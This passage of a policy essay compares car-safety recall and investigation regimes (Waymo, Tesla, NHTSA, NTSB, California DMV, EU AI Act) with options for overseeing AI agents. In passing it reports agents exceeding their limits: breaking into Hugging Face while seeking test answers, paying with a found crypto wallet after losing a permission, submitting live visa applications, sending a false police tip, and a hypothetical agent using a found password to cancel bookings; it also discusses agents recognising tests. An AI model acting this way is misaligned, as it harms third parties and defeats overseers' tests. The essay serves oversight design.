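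Waymo fixed another fault before filing a recall for it. One of its cars had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, then had a collision after something briefly blocked the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November 2026 and filed the recall on 19 November.

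Companies should install a fix as soon as it is ready, and a regulator shouldn't make them wait for paperwork. But until a company files that paperwork, outsiders may not know there was a fault, so they can't check whether the fix removed it. A company can also spend months treating a fault as an area for improvement before it accepts that the five-day deadline has started.

A regulator for agents could count the filing deadline from the day a developer decides to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. Waymo's safety committee made such a decision about school buses almost six weeks before the recall. The decision leaves a dated record and shows that someone at the company thought the fault was serious. Some developers might delay urgent fixes to avoid filing, so the rule should also cover any fix for an event that the developer has already had to report.

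### Restricting the cars while engineers work on a remedy

Waymo can also make its cars safer by limiting where they drive. On 20 April 2026, the day one of its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. According to the recall report NHTSA published in May, this was an interim remedy and Waymo was still developing the final one.

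Waymo was in the same position when it filed its November recall over closed freeway lanes. It listed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November it updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", Wilkins reported, but three days later three more cars entered lanes coned off for construction. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide, shortly after California had barred it from freeways in the state. At the end of November it still had no permanent remedy, according to Rivers.

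How well a restriction works depends on whether the company knows where the danger is. A ban on all freeway driving is easy to apply and prevents every entry into a closed freeway lane. A rule about roads likely to flood depends on forecasts and maps, and a rule about planned roadworks depends on road authorities announcing them correctly. Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that companies struggle to carry out such restrictions because they keep meeting situations they didn't expect.

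Koopman lists three cases in which a quick fix failed before Waymo announced a recall: construction zones, floods and school buses. The construction-zone case fits this description well, but the flood case fits less well, at least going by Waymo's report, which lists one event and a decision to recall four days later.

### A fault that seems to have returned

The two freeway recalls in 2026 describe very similar behaviour:

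| | June recall | November recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicles** | 3,871, all with the fifth-generation driving system | 4,488, with the fifth- or sixth-generation system |
| **Behaviour** | Entering freeway construction zones and driving there at speed | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing to drive in them |
| **Events listed** | 13, from 11 April to 18 May | 11, from 1 October to 9 November |
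| **Earlier step that failed** | Restrictions, followed by better awareness of planned closures | A software update on 6 November |
| **Remedy** | Software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows down inside them | Still in development |

Waymo began installing the June remedy on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, four days before it finished updating every car, according to the amended report that NHTSA published. It is unclear from the report whether Waymo sent only updated cars back to freeways. The company also gave its remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone, which suggests it didn't expect the software to prevent every entry.

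The three cars that drove past cones on 9 November did much the same as seven cars had done in May, so the June remedy may have been too narrow, or a later software release may have undone it. The sixth-generation cars complicate the comparison, because the June recall did not include them. Waymo could learn more by running the June software on simulations of the November scenes. If the simulated cars entered the closed lanes, the remedy had never covered those scenes, and if they stayed out, a later change would be the more likely cause.

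Waymo needs to correct the November defect whether it is new or old. If it is the old defect, NHTSA also has reason to ask how Waymo tested the June remedy and why it declared the remedy complete. NHTSA's form has a space for the number of a related recall, but the agency could not learn either of those things from the number alone. A developer that files a second recall for similar agent behaviour should have to explain why the earlier fix did not prevent it.

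### Whether an update deserves the word "recall"

In February 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that calling an over-the-air update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". Nobody returns the car, and many owners get the fix while they sleep. The word "recall" may alarm owners who don't need to do anything, or teach them to ignore recalls that do require a visit to a dealer. It can also make a company that frequently corrects its software look worse than one that leaves faults unfixed.

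NHTSA says a defect requires a recall however the company repairs it. In 2021 the agency asked Tesla to file a recall for an Autopilot update or explain the "technical and/or legal basis for declining to do so". Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, objected that the update was a proactive improvement and not a response to a defect. Some updates are proactive improvements, and if every change that made a car safer required a recall, companies would have a reason to make fewer of them. But a company can describe almost any repair as an improvement, so its description can't settle whether an update fixes a defect.

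Another Tesla investigation shows what the recall label adds. Smart Summon lets an owner call a parked car with a phone. Tesla sent owners six updates to improve it, and NHTSA then closed its inquiry, apparently without a recall. Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists. The public file describes the updates. But Tesla had declared no defect, so it owed no progress reports on a remedy, and NHTSA had no recall to later review for adequacy.

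A recall creates those obligations and requires the company to describe the fault publicly. Koopman asks why Waymo did not file its quick fixes as recalls from the start, and whether it even told NHTSA about them.

A law on agents could keep these duties but use a plainer name than "recall", such as "defect notice". The EU's AI Act keeps the word "recall" but widens it to include disabling an AI system or taking it out of service, so nobody has to return anything. The name matters less than ensuring that developers can't avoid the rule by calling a repair an upgrade.

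### Testing Tesla's Autopilot remedy

The most detailed recall query on driving software concerns Tesla's December 2023 recall of Autopilot, number 23V838. To strengthen Autopilot's weak checks on drivers, Tesla made five changes:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| **Drivers did not realise that steering had switched off** | An optional way of starting Autopilot with one pull of a lever. If the driver then overrides the steering by accident, speed control switches off too and the car slows noticeably |
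| **Drivers used Autopilot away from highways** | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| **Drivers stopped watching soon after starting it** | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| **Drivers repeatedly ignored warnings** | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera |
| **Drivers could miss the alerts** | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

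NHTSA opened its query, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip on a slippery road, and in five the driver apparently switched off the steering accidentally. NHTSA had identified these same three types of crash before the recall.

Twenty crashes don't show that the remedy failed. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the last year or so that it examined before the recall, or about 18 a month. Twenty crashes between the recall and the query come to four or five a month. That looks like a large improvement, but the comparison is weak because Tesla was still installing the update for part of the period, reports arrive late, and NHTSA called its count preliminary. Drivers may also have used Autopilot less. To measure the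 effect, NHTSA needed to know how far cars had driven with Autopilot on, before and after they received the update.

The agency had more direct reasons to doubt the remedy. Its engineers covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the attention warnings began before and after the update. The remedy might still help when the camera can see the driver. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could change it even while driving, so a car could have the remedy installed with one of its five parts turned off. Tesla had also changed the monitoring's sensitivity after release, so NHTSA had to investigate a remedy that was still changing.

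In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (6 May 2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for the distance driven each week since the recall, split by whether Autopilot was in use with the remedy, in use without it, or not in use. NHTSA also asked how many cars had the one-pull setting switched on each week, whether Tesla had tested the changes on people, and whether it had predicted how many crashes the changes would prevent. A prediction would be useful because investigators could compare it with the results, and a company can't adjust it afterwards to match them.

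NHTSA also asked about updates that Tesla released outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes on slippery roads, and another concerned high-speed collisions in turning lanes. If crashes fell after several updates, investigators would have trouble telling which one was responsible. Releasing each update to some cars earlier than others would help, provided the delay did not leave people in serious danger.

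By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced no result, and the public still had no official finding on whether drivers were paying more attention. The query had been open for more than two and a half years, compared with the agency's target of eight months, and Tesla had filed all eight of its quarterly reports.

### How long a clean period has to last

Suppose a fault causes 1.5 violations a week, the rate at which Austin's school district recorded them before Waymo's update. If violations occur independently and the true rate hasn't changed, the chance of seeing none in *t* weeks is e<sup>−1.5*t*</sup>. For two weeks this is e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%, so two weeks without a violation are reasonable evidence that something has improved.

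They are poor evidence of a large improvement. If the rate had fallen by only half, two clean weeks would still occur 22% of the time. To show that the rate has fallen at least tenfold, we have to make a remaining rate of 0.15 a week look just as unlikely, and that takes 20 clean weeks, since 0.15 × 20 is also 3. Any violation during the period lengthens the wait:

| Violations after the fix | Weeks needed to show any fall | Weeks needed to show at least a tenfold fall |
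|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2 | 20 |
| **1** | 3.2 | 32 |
| **2** | 4.2 | 42 |

A rule requiring 20 weeks without a violation would be very strict. A fix that cut the violation rate tenfold would pass only 5% of the time, because we would still expect three violations in that period. Even a fix that cut the rate a hundredfold would fail about one time in four. A regulator should therefore decide in advance how much improvement it needs and how many further violations it will accept, instead of treating every new violation as proof that the fix failed.

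The test also has to begin on a date chosen in advance. Even at an unchanged rate of 1.5 a week, a full year would almost certainly contain at least one clean two-week period, which a company could pick out afterwards.

Counting weeks without an incident is a useful test of a fix only if the cars encounter the hazard as often as before. Two weeks without school bus violations mean nothing during the summer holidays, and freeway incidents will stop while a company keeps its cars off freeways. It would be better to count encounters with stopped buses or closed lanes instead of weeks.

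Waymo's construction-zone events also show why it matters whether events are independent. Five of the 13 happened on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Waymo's report lists none for four weeks between those days, though Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of that time. Several cars can meet the same closure on one day, so the number of separate closures is a better basis for judging a quiet period than the number of cars that entered them. Treating the April events as independent would have made the four weeks look very reassuring, even though seven more events followed.

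### The same test for an agent

If an agent shows a fault once in 100,000 tasks, the same calculation requires 300,000 clean tasks to show any improvement and 3 million to show a tenfold one. How long this takes depends on who is counting. The imaginary developer from earlier sections, with 100 million tasks a month, would finish quickly:

| Who runs the tasks | Tasks a day | Time to show any fall | Time to show at least a tenfold fall |
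|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer, on all its work** | 3.3 million | 2 hours | 22 hours |
| **The developer, on 5% of its work** | 167,000 | 1.8 days | 18 days |
| **A small deployer** | 1,000 | 300 days | More than 8 years |

A small deployer can't check a fix for a rare fault by watching its own agent. It needs the developer to combine results from many customers and publish them along with the number of tasks and the faults found. The combined figures can still hide a problem if they include many customers whose agents lack the relevant tool.

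Finding no recorded faults after a fix is also weak evidence that it worked if people may not notice the fault, as with stolen data. If the developer changes its monitoring along with the model, recorded faults may fall only because the new monitor misses more of them. Investigators should run the old monitor alongside the new one for a while.

Saved cases make the check much faster. If an agent deleted a database in 3% of reruns before the fix, 100 clean reruns afterwards would show an improvement with about 95% confidence, since an unchanged agent would have only about a 5% chance (0.97<sup>100</sup>) of producing them. Showing that the rate had fallen tenfold, to 0.3%, would take about 1,000 clean reruns, which a developer might complete in an afternoon. But the result applies only to that case. The agent may still delete data if the request is worded differently, so the developer should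 vary the wording, the tools and the surrounding files, and then monitor real use.

### Rolling back, restricting or withdrawing an agent

OpenAI released its excessively flattering version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. By its own account, it changed the model's standing instructions two days later as a stopgap, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The rollback took about a day. Waymo needed 13 days to install its remedy for construction zones and seven weeks to install its remedy for gates, although it owned all the cars.

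A developer can also remove the tool or permission that made the harm possible, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off freeways, or withdraw access to the agent altogether.

| | Rolling back the model | Removing a tool or permission | Withdrawing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can do it** | The developer, if it hosts the model | Whoever controls the tool, often the deployer | The developer, if it hosts the model |
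| **What it stops** | Faults that arrived with the new version | One route to harm | All use of the hosted agent |
| **What remains** | Older faults, and any that both versions share | The tendency that caused the harm | Copies that other people host |
| **Main cost** | Loss of later improvements, including security fixes | Loss of a useful function | Customers lose the service |

When a developer rolls back, it already knows how the old version behaves. Rolling back works best when the fault is new, as it was with GPT-4o, but it can bring back problems that the new version had fixed. Anthropic's older Opus 4.7 did better than Mythos 5 in a simulated test, but it too had attacked a real company, so returning to it would not have solved the problem.

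Removing a permission is easier to check than changing a model's behaviour. If an agent should no longer be able to delete live data, an engineer can check this by attempting a deletion. But agents sometimes find other routes, as OpenAI's model did when it paid with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found. An agent without a delete tool may still be able to write a program that deletes files. The engineer should therefore test whether the agent can produce the forbidden result by any route, as well as whether the tool is gone.

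For the deleted sales records in the earlier example, I would expect the quickest useful response to be a change in permissions.

The hosting company could make every deletion reversible for 30 days while the developer worked on the model. That would protect shop owners even if the agent kept misreading vague requests.

Withdrawing access is the safest choice when nobody knows how an agent caused harm or what it might do next, but the withdrawal can also cause harm. For example, a hospital that uses an agent to arrange appointments may have no staff ready to take over. Where a sudden stop would be dangerous, a regulator could let the agent continue with a person approving each action, or restrict it to reading records.

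### Customers and copies that stay on the old version

Some customers don't want the newest model. A business may have spent months testing one version and writing instructions for it, and another version may respond differently to those instructions. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. That was an ordinary product change, but a safety fix could meet the same resistance.

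Developers often let business customers stay on a dated version for this reason. After a defect finding, the developer could immediately remove the dangerous permission from the old version and give customers a short period to test the replacement version. A customer that needed longer would have to show that its own safeguards prevented the harm. If the fault could seriously harm outsiders, convenience would be a poor reason for any delay.

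The developer has far less control once it has published a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer's permission, and may have changed it or passed it on. The developer can remove the official download, publish a corrected version and ask hosting companies to stop offering the old one, but it can't update or disable private copies, or tell how many exist. Even Tesla, which can update its cars remotely and knew how many lacked the Autopilot remedy, still had almost 24,000 without it after two years.

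A regulator could publish a list of defective models, identified by the hash of each file, and require larger deployers to check it. This would miss modified copies, whose hashes differ, so deployers would also have to record which original model theirs came from. Neither requirement would stop people who ignore the law. For published models, more of the testing therefore has to happen before release. Publication also helps investigators, who can keep the faulty version and test it without asking its developer.

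### Fixes that cause new faults or only pass the test

A safety fix can interact badly with older features, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. Similarly, training an agent to be more careful about deleting data may also make it ask for approval so often that users approve deletions without reading the requests. The recorded number of unauthorised deletions would then fall partly because these deletions counted as authorised.

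The developer should test a fix on ordinary tasks as well as on the original failure. Releasing the fix to a small share of users first would reveal some new faults before they reached everyone, but it would leave the other users with the original fault for longer. A temporary restriction can make that delay acceptable. For example, if the fault involved deletions, the developer could block them for all users while trying the new model on 5% of tasks.

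A later release can also accidentally undo a fix. Developers should keep the saved cases from each recall in their standard tests for every new version, including models sold under another name. NHTSA's five years of progress reports would be of little use for an agent if they covered only the recalled version, since customers may have stopped using it within months.

An agent may also pass these tests only because it recognises them. Car regulators faced a deliberate version of this problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers helped expose the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

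Investigators can build tests for an agent from records of real tasks, with private details removed, and compare the fault rate in these tests with the rate in actual use. If the agent fails in 1% of tests and 3% of similar real tasks, the tests are probably missing something. Investigators can also check whether the agent fails more often in test runs where it doesn't mention being tested. This check is imperfect because an agent may suspect a test without saying so. A regulator deciding whether to end a recall should therefore give more weight to results from real use than to test results.

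### The European Union's power to order a recall

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Before making a request, it may discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding commitments instead, much as NHTSA usually obtains recalls without ordering them. National authorities have separate powers over AI systems, including the power to require corrective action or a recall.

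Recalling a whole model to stop one dangerous agent would often be excessive. If the fault appears only when the model runs unattended with permission to move money, the Commission could ask the provider to restrict that use and leave harmless uses such as translation unrestricted. But the provider may not know which customers have connected a payment tool, so it would need information from deployers to apply such a narrow restriction.

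Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents fit badly into a law that assumes a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once deployed. They also warn that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention. After an incident involving a payment agent, for example, a national authority might examine the deployer's system while the AI Office examined the model, with neither able to see the whole failure.

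If a model's weights have been published, the Commission could make the provider stop distributing them and could act against companies that offered the model in the EU, but a recall order would not erase the copies on people's own computers. A provider that hosts the model itself could comply within hours. The Commission would then have to decide when to allow the model back, and if the fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, a demonstration of a few hundred tasks would be almost no evidence that the fix works.

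## Choosing who investigates

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Waymo did not file its recall with NHTSA until 19 November, and the NTSB has not yet published a probable cause for any of the school bus incidents it began investigating in January. The three agencies work at different speeds largely because they have different powers. Anyone designing a system for investigating AI agent incidents has to decide which of these powers an investigator needs.

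### NHTSA, the NTSB and California

NHTSA can demand documents, fine companies and order recalls. But before ordering a recall, it must conclude that a defect exists and hear the manufacturer's side. It may then have to defend the order in court. It has no general power to take cars off the road while it investigates.

The NTSB can subpoena evidence, but it can only recommend changes. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida, it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their driver assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied, but Tesla still had not replied in early 2020, according to the NTSB's chairman. Tesla recalled Autopilot only in December 2023, at NHTSA's urging.

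A company needs a permit from California's DMV to run driverless cars. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026) explained in a letter about Waymo's service that the DMV grants a permit only if satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The DMV can make the company show this, whereas NHTSA has to show for itself that a risk is unreasonable.

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited the Burlingame incident, similar ones on 18 May, and one on 6 November in which a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*),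 so it can collect the evidence it needs to get the ban lifted.

Six days is very fast, but the DMV already knew about the fault and did not have to explain why the cars kept entering construction zones. Its order of 11 November came 177 days after the incidents of 18 May, though Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for part of that time. The public did not learn of the order until 17 November, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

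The DMV's authority ends at the state line. Waymo chose to stop its freeway service in other states too, but another company might not have.

| | NHTSA | NTSB | California DMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can demand evidence** | Yes | Yes | Yes, from permit holders |
| **Can stop the behaviour** | Through a recall | No | Yes, at once, within California |
| **What it has to establish** | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk | The probable cause | That the cars are no longer safe enough for their permit |
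| **Speed in a Waymo case** | 25 days from the filmed school bus incident in Atlanta to opening an investigation | About two months from opening to a preliminary account, and no probable cause after ten months | Six days from the incident to the ban |

A power to suspend is easier to use if it can be applied narrowly. In October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. The state's newer rules let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or the weather it can operate in, instead of suspending its permits, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A regulator of AI agents with this power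 could forbid unattended access to payment systems and leave the rest of a service running. But it would first need a permit system, because developers of agents don't need a permit.

### Inspectors who don't assign blame

Britain plans to keep incident investigation separate from enforcement. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. According to *Beyond the green light*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths, the government has modelled their role on the country's air, rail and marine accident branches, which identify lessons without assigning blame. A separate scheme will have the power to impose fines, issue compliance notices, and suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation.

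The inspectors are still only planned. Almost all of the Act depends on secondary legislation, according to SHMA's *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*, and the government collected answers until March 2026 to 125 questions, including what skills the inspectors would need. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the transport minister, Lightwood (2026), announced a further consultation in June. The government has said it aims to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

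United Nations vehicle rules rely on the manufacturer to report and on the authority that approved the vehicle to respond. Since 2021, UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, has required manufacturers to monitor their cars in use and report critical incidents to that authority. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation that covers automated driving in general and includes broader monitoring and reporting duties. It sent the draft to the UN's vehicle forum for a vote in June. New UN regulations take about six months to enter into force after adoption, so these duties could not apply before 2027. They would not bind American robotaxi companies at home, because the United States doesn't belong to the agreement behind them.

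An authority that approves vehicles can compare a report with what the manufacturer promised before approval, but it may be reluctant to find that it should never have approved the vehicle. California's DMV has the same conflict of interest because it issued Waymo's permit. The NTSB has no role in approvals, and it often criticises regulators as well as companies.

### Why candour and punishment conflict

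An engineer who writes down exactly what failed, and when colleagues first knew, helps other companies avoid the same mistake. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the same document could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew. US law reduces this problem for the NTSB by keeping its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The NTSB also lets a manufacturer's engineers take part in an investigation if the company follows the agency's rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from a crash investigation after the company published information without permission.

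California's dispute with OpenAI shows what can happen without such an arrangement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent the company a subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued it on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had told Bonta's investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That count now appears in the case against OpenAI. Other developers may conclude that they should count such incidents less carefully or give investigators narrower answers.

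But without the subpoena, the public might never have heard of the other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI withheld information even from an investigator with legal powers, and would probably have given less to a voluntary scheme.

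A law can protect frank analysis without protecting the underlying facts. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI governance institute GovAI, recommends trying out "safe harbours" for companies that report early and candidly. A sensible safe harbour would stop regulators from using a company's own explanation to punish it, but still let them demand the logs. If it covered the logs too, a company could prevent regulators from using the most damaging evidence against it by submitting that evidence voluntarily.

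### Independence, expertise and money

Investigators' independence depends on who can dismiss them. The NTSB's five members serve fixed terms, but President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies need independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. This would reduce political pressure, but an auditor that depends on a few large developers for income may be slow to criticise them.

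Expertise is the harder problem for a regulator like NHTSA, whose defects office already misses its own deadlines. A body that investigates AI agents needs people who can rerun a model from a saved record and recognise a misleading answer. Most of these people work for developers, which usually pay far more than governments. Hiring them on short contracts would help, as long as they did not investigate a recent employer.

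The cost of an investigation varies widely with the question. The 3,000 or so reruns needed to catch a rare failure would cost about $15,000 at a hypothetical price of $5 each. Retraining a leading model to test one explanation could cost many millions. An investigator could require the developer to do the retraining, but would then rely on the company under investigation for the result. A levy on large developers could pay for independent work, provided the law set the amount, so that companies couldn't threaten to withhold the money.

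The NTSB manages with about 400 employees by choosing its cases. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States but only a few road crashes. A board for agents would have to be similarly selective, and another body would still need to handle routine reports.

### Who investigates agents now

The developer usually investigates incidents involving its own AI agents, and often only the developer knows there is anything to investigate. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice form had instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's live website. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay.

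Developers are well placed to investigate incidents involving their own agents because they have the model, the logs and the engineers. Anthropic reran its cybersecurity incidents and obtained evidence that no outsider could have obtained alone. It also judged its own models more harshly in its second account than in its first.

But the same company decides which incidents deserve a report, which explanations to test and when to publish. It may be sued over what it finds, and it has a product to sell. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October, which gives it a legal reason to disclose serious risks but a financial reason to describe them mildly. Even an honest developer may look hardest for causes that are easy to fix.

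The victim may investigate too, but it can see only what happened on its own systems. Hugging Face found that OpenAI's agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data. Both statements may be true if each company meant its own customers, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's statement would get the wrong impression.

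Outside bodies have mostly worked with the access companies allowed. METR examined the Hugging Face attack, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models for similar behaviour, but neither can order a developer to hand over records. GovAI notes that the Hugging Face investigations were voluntary and limited, and that California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

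The US government has begun to build its own channel for reporting AI incidents. In October the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design the process. The department also buys AI, so it has an interest in good relations with some of the companies that would report to it.

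The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include preserving evidence, telling affected parties and notifying the government. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. They exclude actions that an attacker directed, so ordinary cybersecurity teams would probably handle EchoLeak, the hidden-email attack on Microsoft's Copilot. An investigator may not know whether an attacker was involved until well into the investigation, so somebody has to be responsible for the case before then.

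Congress may investigate as well. House Democrats have signalled that they plan to look into AI companies over the agents' break-ins (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). A congressional committee can force executives to testify in public, but it is poorly suited to finding which step in a 2,000-step log went wrong.

### Four kinds of investigator

In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The Department of Homeland Security had set up a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022, drawing on the NTSB's example. That board had no power to subpoena evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. It still published a severe report in 2024, finding that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in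 to officials' email. The department dismissed all the members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. A new board would need subpoena power and a basis in statute that no cabinet secretary could remove.

GovAI would require independent investigations of serious enough incidents and near misses. It would also require the developer to plan a repair and someone to check that the developer carried it out. These last two requirements go beyond what the NTSB can do, and they answer the main objection to a board, that companies may ignore it as Tesla ignored the NTSB.

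A regulator with defect powers could order the repair itself. Bills in Congress contain parts of this idea. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would combine independent audits and incident reporting with an emergency authority, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. An emergency power suits rare disasters, but most agent faults resemble the school bus problem and need a narrower order that a regulator can use often.

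Government evaluators could also work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. They might come to share the outlook of the companies' staff, so they should rotate between companies and report to a superior elsewhere. The government would also need enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that one proposed framework for testing models before release would let developers go ahead if the government's evaluators missed a deadline, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on adequate staffing. It also noted that there are roughly five leading developers, few enough for a government team to assess directly.

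International channels would handle incidents that no single country has full information about. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed in 1986 to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might spread radiation across borders. An equivalent for agents could be a list of on-call officials in each country. With such a list, OpenAI would not have had to report the Medicare breach to an address for tips from the public. Developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notification of whoever needs to act. An industry channel can be quick, but its members decide what to share through it.

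### Aviation and cybersecurity as rival models

Critics of the car model can point to aviation's confidential reporting. Since 1976, NASA has run a system where pilots and other aviation workers in the United States can report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names and has no power to punish the people who report. The aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation that the person reports within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

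This suits agents because most of their known incidents injured nobody but revealed something other developers should know. Employees also often learn of incidents first, and a confidential channel would have given those at OpenAI who reportedly knew about the German wiki another place to report it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public, all sent to an independent outside body.

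But a pilot who reports a mistake has little to gain from hiding it and may die if others repeat it, whereas a company can profit from an unsafe product for years. Removing names also works poorly when there are about five leading developers, since a description of the model may identify the company. In aviation, confidential reports supplement compulsory accident investigations and the power to ground aircraft. Without similar powers over developers, a regulator of AI agents would receive reports from the most conscientious people and have no control over the rest.

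Others would start from cybersecurity breach rules, because many agent incidents are break-ins and governments already have staff who handle them at any hour. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that loses control of personal data ordinarily has 72 hours to tell the authorities, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. NHTSA's crash-reporting order lacks that second duty. Breach rules also apply to the organisation that holds the data, so they would cover deployers that no regulator of models could list.

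Breach rules work well for the first few days of an incident but less well for the later work. A security team can close a case once it has removed the intruder and fixed the vulnerability. But when the intruder is a commercial model, thousands of other customers may still be running it, and somebody has to change the model or restrict what it can do. Breach rules would also miss the false police tip and perhaps the visa applications, since neither involved stolen data.

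Each rival model has something the automotive model lacks, but neither provides a way to make a developer correct its product. If a government could set up only one new body, a regulator with defect powers would be the best choice, because it could add a confidential reporting channel later, while a body that only ran such a channel could not give itself the power to order a repair. The regulator would need to keep the people who read confidential reports separate from those who decide on penalties.

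### One incident in three countries

Suppose a Californian developer trains and hosts a model, and an Irish company uses it as an agent to arrange freight. While looking for space on a full ship, the agent finds a password in an old email, enters the booking system of a shipping company in Singapore and cancels 400 other customers' bookings. The model and its training records are in California, the agent's instructions and permissions are in Ireland, and the cancelled bookings are in Singapore.

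| Design | Who would have jurisdiction | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect regulator in the US** | The US regulator, over the developer | The Irish company's records, and perhaps any right to act on harm abroad |
| **State permits** | California, over the developer | Power over use elsewhere, unless the permit covers it |
| **Independent US board** | The board, if its law covers harm abroad | Any power to order a change |
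| **Evaluators inside the developer** | The US government, over the developer | The deployer's instructions and the shipping company's records |
| **Confidential reporting** | Nobody | A promise of immunity that binds prosecutors in other countries |
| **Breach rules** | Singapore's authorities, and Ireland's if personal data was involved | Any power to correct the model |
| **International channel** | Whichever country its members had agreed on | Power to enforce the findings |

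A US defect regulator could do the most good, because a change to the hosted model would protect customers in every country. But a law copied from the Safety Act, which exists to protect people on American roads, might not count a loss in Singapore. The law would have to cover harm done abroad by products that American companies host or export. If the developer sold the model in the EU, the European Commission could also act against it, and the two regulators might demand different corrections to the same model.

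Under international aviation rules, the country where an accident happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the aircraft's registration, operator, designer and manufacturer may each send a representative. Under the same rule, Singapore would lead here, with Ireland taking part as the deployer's country and the United States as the developer's. If the bookings were stored in a Japanese data centre, however, the agent's last action would strictly have happened in Japan, so a rule for agents should use the harmed organisation's location instead.

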